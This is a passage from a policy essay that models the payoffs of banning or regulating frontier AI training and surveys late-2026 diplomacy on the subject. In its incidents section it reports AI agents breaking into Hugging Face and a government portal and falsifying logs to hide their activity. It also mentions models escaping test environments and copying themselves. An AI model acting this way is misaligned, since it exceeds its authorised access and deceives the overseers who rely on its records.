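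20 × (1 − *d*) − 30 × *d* = 20 − 50*d*

Cheating stops being worthwhile only when *d* exceeds 40%. If inspectors detected 30% of violations, cheating would still be worth 5 on average, and a ban would be unlikely to last.

Regulation is another choice. Suppose it halves the risk but slows development, which reduces the benefits of success from 10 to 8. Its expected value is then 8 − 54*p*.

| The state's estimate of the risk | Continue without limits | Regulate | Ban | Best choice |
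|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0 | Continue |
| 5% | 4.5 | 5.3 | 0 | Regulate |
| 12% | −3.2 | 1.5 | 0 | Regulate |
| 20% | −12 | −2.8 | 0 | Ban |

Regulation is the best choice for a state that puts the risk between about 4% and 15%. Miotti claims that merely slowing down does not reduce the risk at all. If the same were true of regulation, it would be worse than continuing, whatever the level of risk, and a ban would be the best choice for a state that puts the risk above 9%. Amodei and Miotti could therefore accept the same payoffs and still disagree, because they expect regulation to have different effects.

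The basic model's most serious omission is a second state. Suppose one power puts the risk at 20% and its rival puts it at 5%. The first wants a ban and the second refuses. If the first stops alone, and believes its rival's AI would pose the same danger to everyone, it still faces a 20% chance of losing 100 but gives up the benefits of success. Stopping alone is then worth −20, while continuing is worth −12. A government that sincerely fears catastrophe could therefore still choose to keep developing AI.

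Both powers would prefer regulation to an unrestricted race, because it raises the worried state's expected value from −12 to −2.8 and its rival's from 4.5 to 5.3. The best argument for regulating first is that regulation may be the only agreement that governments with different fears can both accept.

One drawback of regulating first is that fairly effective regulation can delay a ban by making it less dangerous to continue. Without regulation, the rival would prefer a ban once it put the risk above 9%, but with regulation in place, its estimate would have to rise above 15%. The delay would be good if the risk had really fallen, but very bad if governments only believed that it had.

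The model also treats its numbers as fixed. The 9% threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe is assumed to be: at −1,000 instead of −100, a state should prefer a ban at a risk of only about 1%. Secret training would also be worth more once everyone else had stopped, and if its gain rose from 20 to 60, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67% to deter cheating. However, the calculation ignores that a cheating state that believed the danger was real would also fear its own secret project. Inspections good enough to deter cheating might also reveal more than a government could safely allow.

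### Which first agreements make a ban easier

Whether an early agreement leads towards a ban depends a great deal on details that may seem minor when governments sign it.

| Part of the agreement | Makes a later ban easier | Makes a later ban harder |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Forbidden from the first day | Open to anyone who obtains a licence |
| Licences | Short, with fresh evidence for each renewal | Long, or protected from later changes |
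| Burden of proof | On the developer, to show safety | On the regulator, to show danger |
| Information | Inspectors report to the parties | Companies report on themselves |
| National laws | May be stricter than the agreement | May not be stricter |

Long licences would be an especially serious mistake. Under the abandoned Antarctic mining convention, any mining scheme already approved would have survived a later amendment. A ten-year licence to train frontier models could protect its holder in the same way, or oblige governments to pay compensation. With six-month licences, governments could end the training by declining to renew them.

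A few countries may be ready for a ban before the rest, so an international agreement should let its parties pass stricter laws than it requires. Amodei wants American federal law to be a similar minimum that individual states can exceed, and opposes letting companies escape liability just by complying with it. If an international agreement instead promised companies the same rules everywhere, a country that banned frontier training early might violate it.

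The parties should also decide in advance what evidence would make them tighten the rules. If a model escaped its test environment, for example, the agreement could automatically halt larger training runs until the parties voted to resume. Without such a trigger, supporters of a ban would have to build a new majority after each incident, while the companies argued that they had already fixed the problem.

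A good first agreement would therefore regulate current training and immediately ban training runs much larger than any so far. Few companies would lose anything at first, which should make the agreement easier to sign. By signing, the parties would accept that some training is too dangerous to license, and they could later extend the ban by lowering the size limit.

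## Where governments stand in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed an international ban on even the largest AI training runs. They and other governments have begun talks, made verbal promises and announced plans for a later agreement. Most of these efforts are less than a year old.

In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The term covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is a dialogue about AI in general. This could cause trouble later, because a proposal to ban "super intelligence" would seem to be a proposal to ban all AI.

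### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry confirmed this the following week, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". Rivals can easily share that aim, since neither would have to hold back its own companies.

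Xi then made a state visit to Washington in September. The White House announced in a fact sheet that the dialogue would meet again by November and that the two countries would open a channel to communicate about AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

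The US and China are planning a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report such incidents. He said the two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel.

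Compulsory domestic reporting would help prepare for a ban, because a government cannot answer for companies whose work it does not see. But the channel would mostly be used to report accidents and attacks. If a company trained a much larger model without incident, neither side would have anything to report.

Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, so the hotline they agreed on in June 1963 does not explain the partial test ban they signed less than two months later.

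In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the closest the dialogue has come to the subject of a training agreement. Tests before release can keep a dangerous model off the market, but only after the developer has trained it.

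Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, told a panel that the September results of the talks may be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship allows. *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (Tech Times, 2026) reports his account of earlier talks, in which American experts wanted to discuss safety while their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss export controls on chips.

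That is one side's account, but the dispute over chips is real. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested discussing chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. This might work for an exchange of views, but it could not work for a training ban, because inspectors would have to count and track the chips.

### An unwritten promise about military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

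The public evidence for the military promise is mainly one American official's television interview. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the promise, and China's official accounts are vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems.

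Neither government has explained how the promise would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear, for example, whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The promise goes further than the one Xi and Biden made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But even a precise version would regulate only how armies use AI, not how it is trained.

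### "Joint guardrails" and tighter chip controls

At the White House on 20 November, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report carried by WGCU, notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

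In May, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed working together on guardrails. In September, before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). His November announcement was his second change of direction in about six months, so it is weak evidence of a settled policy, though it suggests that American opposition to limits is less fixed than it sounded in September.

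Trump's statements are hard to reconcile because he objects to more than rules made by large groups of countries. VOA quotes him as rejecting "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and a training ban of any kind would do that. In the same statement, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation," which on its own might leave room for a deal between two leaders. A bilateral treaty can also take effect quickly, as the missile treaty of 1987 did.

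On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The best Nvidia AI chip that China can buy is the second-tier H200, which requires a licence. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was developing its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

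These controls could help a later ban by limiting how much frontier training can happen outside the United States and by giving Washington something to offer in return for China's agreement. But China might see an international chip register as another attempt to hold it back. The controls also encourage China to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors know little about.

Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that try. He did this to keep the investment at home. If he carries it out, more of the world's AI chips will be in one country, which could make them easier to find under a later agreement.

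### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain has a more developed plan for an agreement among many countries. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, calls this agreement the Manchester Compact. It would rest on four "guardrails":

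- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from bad actors.

None of these forbids any training or sets a compute threshold, though the first could lead to such limits. In a letter to Burnham, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). If people must be able to control an AI system, and nobody can show that they could control a much more capable one, the obvious conclusion is that companies should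 not build it yet. The British government has not gone that far, and it declined to support the Sobel bill to ban superintelligence.

The compact would probably not be binding, because G20 leaders issue political declarations. They do so by consensus, so the United States could block any wording it disliked. Governments that wanted a binding agreement would also have to negotiate a treaty.

Burnham wants the G20 leaders to sign the compact at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (dates from International Business Times UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). He has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. If training methods keep improving at their historical rate, reaching a given capability will by then take about a third of the compute it takes now.

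The G20 will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Trump has said that Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the summit for governments to discuss. It is unclear how much attention the standards will get there. In July, Patrick cited sources who said the United States was hollowing out the G20's agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026).

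Britain's main strength in these talks is its expertise. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. That could create a group of experts whom several governments trust, and any inspectorate would need such a group.

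### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises research on AI's risks and benefits but does not recommend policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly planned the first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI or can make rules.

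There is currently no international limit for the panel's reports to inform. If governments agreed on one, the panel could become more important, because it could review training compute as the ozone treaty's experts reviewed chemicals.

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Red lines are things AI should never do or be used for, such as launching nuclear weapons. Governments have not reached such an agreement, and the deadline is less than a month away.

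Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his government would encourage superintelligence. Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York that week, mainly to discuss AI, and their private meeting helped produce the incident channel. For now, the UN may therefore matter more to AI diplomacy as a meeting place than as a source of rules.

### What could grow into a ban

The table includes the European Union's AI Act, although it is not a treaty, because it is the only one of these efforts that already imposes binding duties based on the scale of training.

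| Effort | Is it binding? | Does it touch training? | Can governments tighten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese dialogue and incident channel | No | No, though the dialogue may cover tests before release | No procedure announced |
| Shenzhen promise on military AI | No, and it is unwritten | No | No procedure announced |
| Trump's "joint guardrails" | Not yet negotiated | Unknown | Unknown |
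| Manchester Compact | Probably not | Not directly | No procedure proposed |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | The panel can study it | They have no limits to tighten |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Yes, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can change the threshold |

Lowering the EU threshold would put more models under the extra duties but would not forbid anyone from training them. The EU would have to change the law itself to turn those duties into a ban.

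The talks between the United States and China most resemble the ozone convention of 1985, which also set no limits at first. But that convention was a treaty with regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols. Neither government has announced anything similar for the talks, so either could end them by not attending.

### Incidents that moved governments

Several recent AI incidents have influenced diplomacy. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. According to Tech Times, Mythos was the immediate reason AI safety was put on the agenda of the May summit.

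In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nearly 700 AI agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel in September, and Triolo said this kind of break-in was a likely reason to use it.

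In late November a cyberattack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not established who they were. The following week he called for urgent international agreement.

Governments have responded to these incidents with measures against the particular harm involved, such as warning each other, testing models and strengthening cyber defences. The British budget, for example, included £500 million to test frontier AI, fund AI-powered cyber defences, and protect schools, hospitals and councils. None has responded by agreeing to limit training.

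The partial test ban of 1963 was a similar response, and nuclear testing continued underground. If AI companies learn to contain their models better and governments repair their networks, the most visible harm may likewise stop while training continues.

The oil spills of 1989 are a more encouraging precedent for supporters of a ban, because they happened just as governments were deciding whether to sign the Antarctic mining convention. An AI accident might have a similar effect if governments were already considering a draft ban. Researchers have written such drafts, but no group of governments is considering one.

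AI incidents can also encourage governments to race, whereas photographs of landmine victims never gave a government a reason to make more mines. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### Warnings from the people who build AI

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the approach of superintelligence. VOA quoted him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He wants researchers to leave the "default path" and develop AI that gives people more autonomy. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, went further in response to the essay, writing that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting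 for 2027.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected a large number of hacking incidents in 2027, some possibly involving AI that copies itself from computer to computer. In the July letter, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had already asked for the ability to slow down.

Experts also helped prepare the ban on blinding lasers, but many of the people now warning about AI are building it. Although they know the technology better than outsiders do, a sceptical official may wonder why they keep building it if they believe their own warnings.

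Governments depend on the leaders of AI companies for much of their information about frontier AI. Before his November appeal, Burnham phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research. The AI Security Institute has independent experts, but it says it is "highly uncertain" about whether AI will develop beyond human control.

### Polls and elections

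Polls suggest that many Americans would accept either regulation or a ban. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind that year's statement against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure combines people who want a moratorium with people who want a permanent ban, so it does not show how many want each.

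Gallup found earlier in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. If both samples were representative, at least 44% of adults held both views. The pollsters did not ask whether the United States should stop if China continued, which is the choice the American government thinks it faces. Both polls also predate the incidents of 2026.

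Elections may put more pressure on politicians than polls do. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, as the sponsors of the Sanders and Casar bill had hoped. But Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

In the same elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited data centre construction, according to WGCU. Many communities object to the noise and environmental effects. Their opposition could slow frontier training, but a company could satisfy many of these voters by building somewhere else.

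Local elections may have influenced an international ban before, when Green gains in Tasmania preceded Australia's rejection of the Antarctic mining treaty. But that decision cost Australia almost nothing, whereas an American president who agreed to a training ban would stop one of the country's most valuable industries.

### What Washington and Beijing still expect to gain

The great powers usually gave up weapons once they thought they could do without them, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think it can do without frontier AI. In May Bessent said the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", which suggests he wants to protect that lead. McGuire believes China is close enough to think it can catch up. Each country therefore has little reason to stop in its current position.

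Military competition adds to the difficulty. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their opponents. He expects deadly AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

The history of chemical weapons supports only part of this prediction. Even after the gas attack on Halabja, governments did not finish a full ban until Washington and Moscow no longer expected to need their own stocks.
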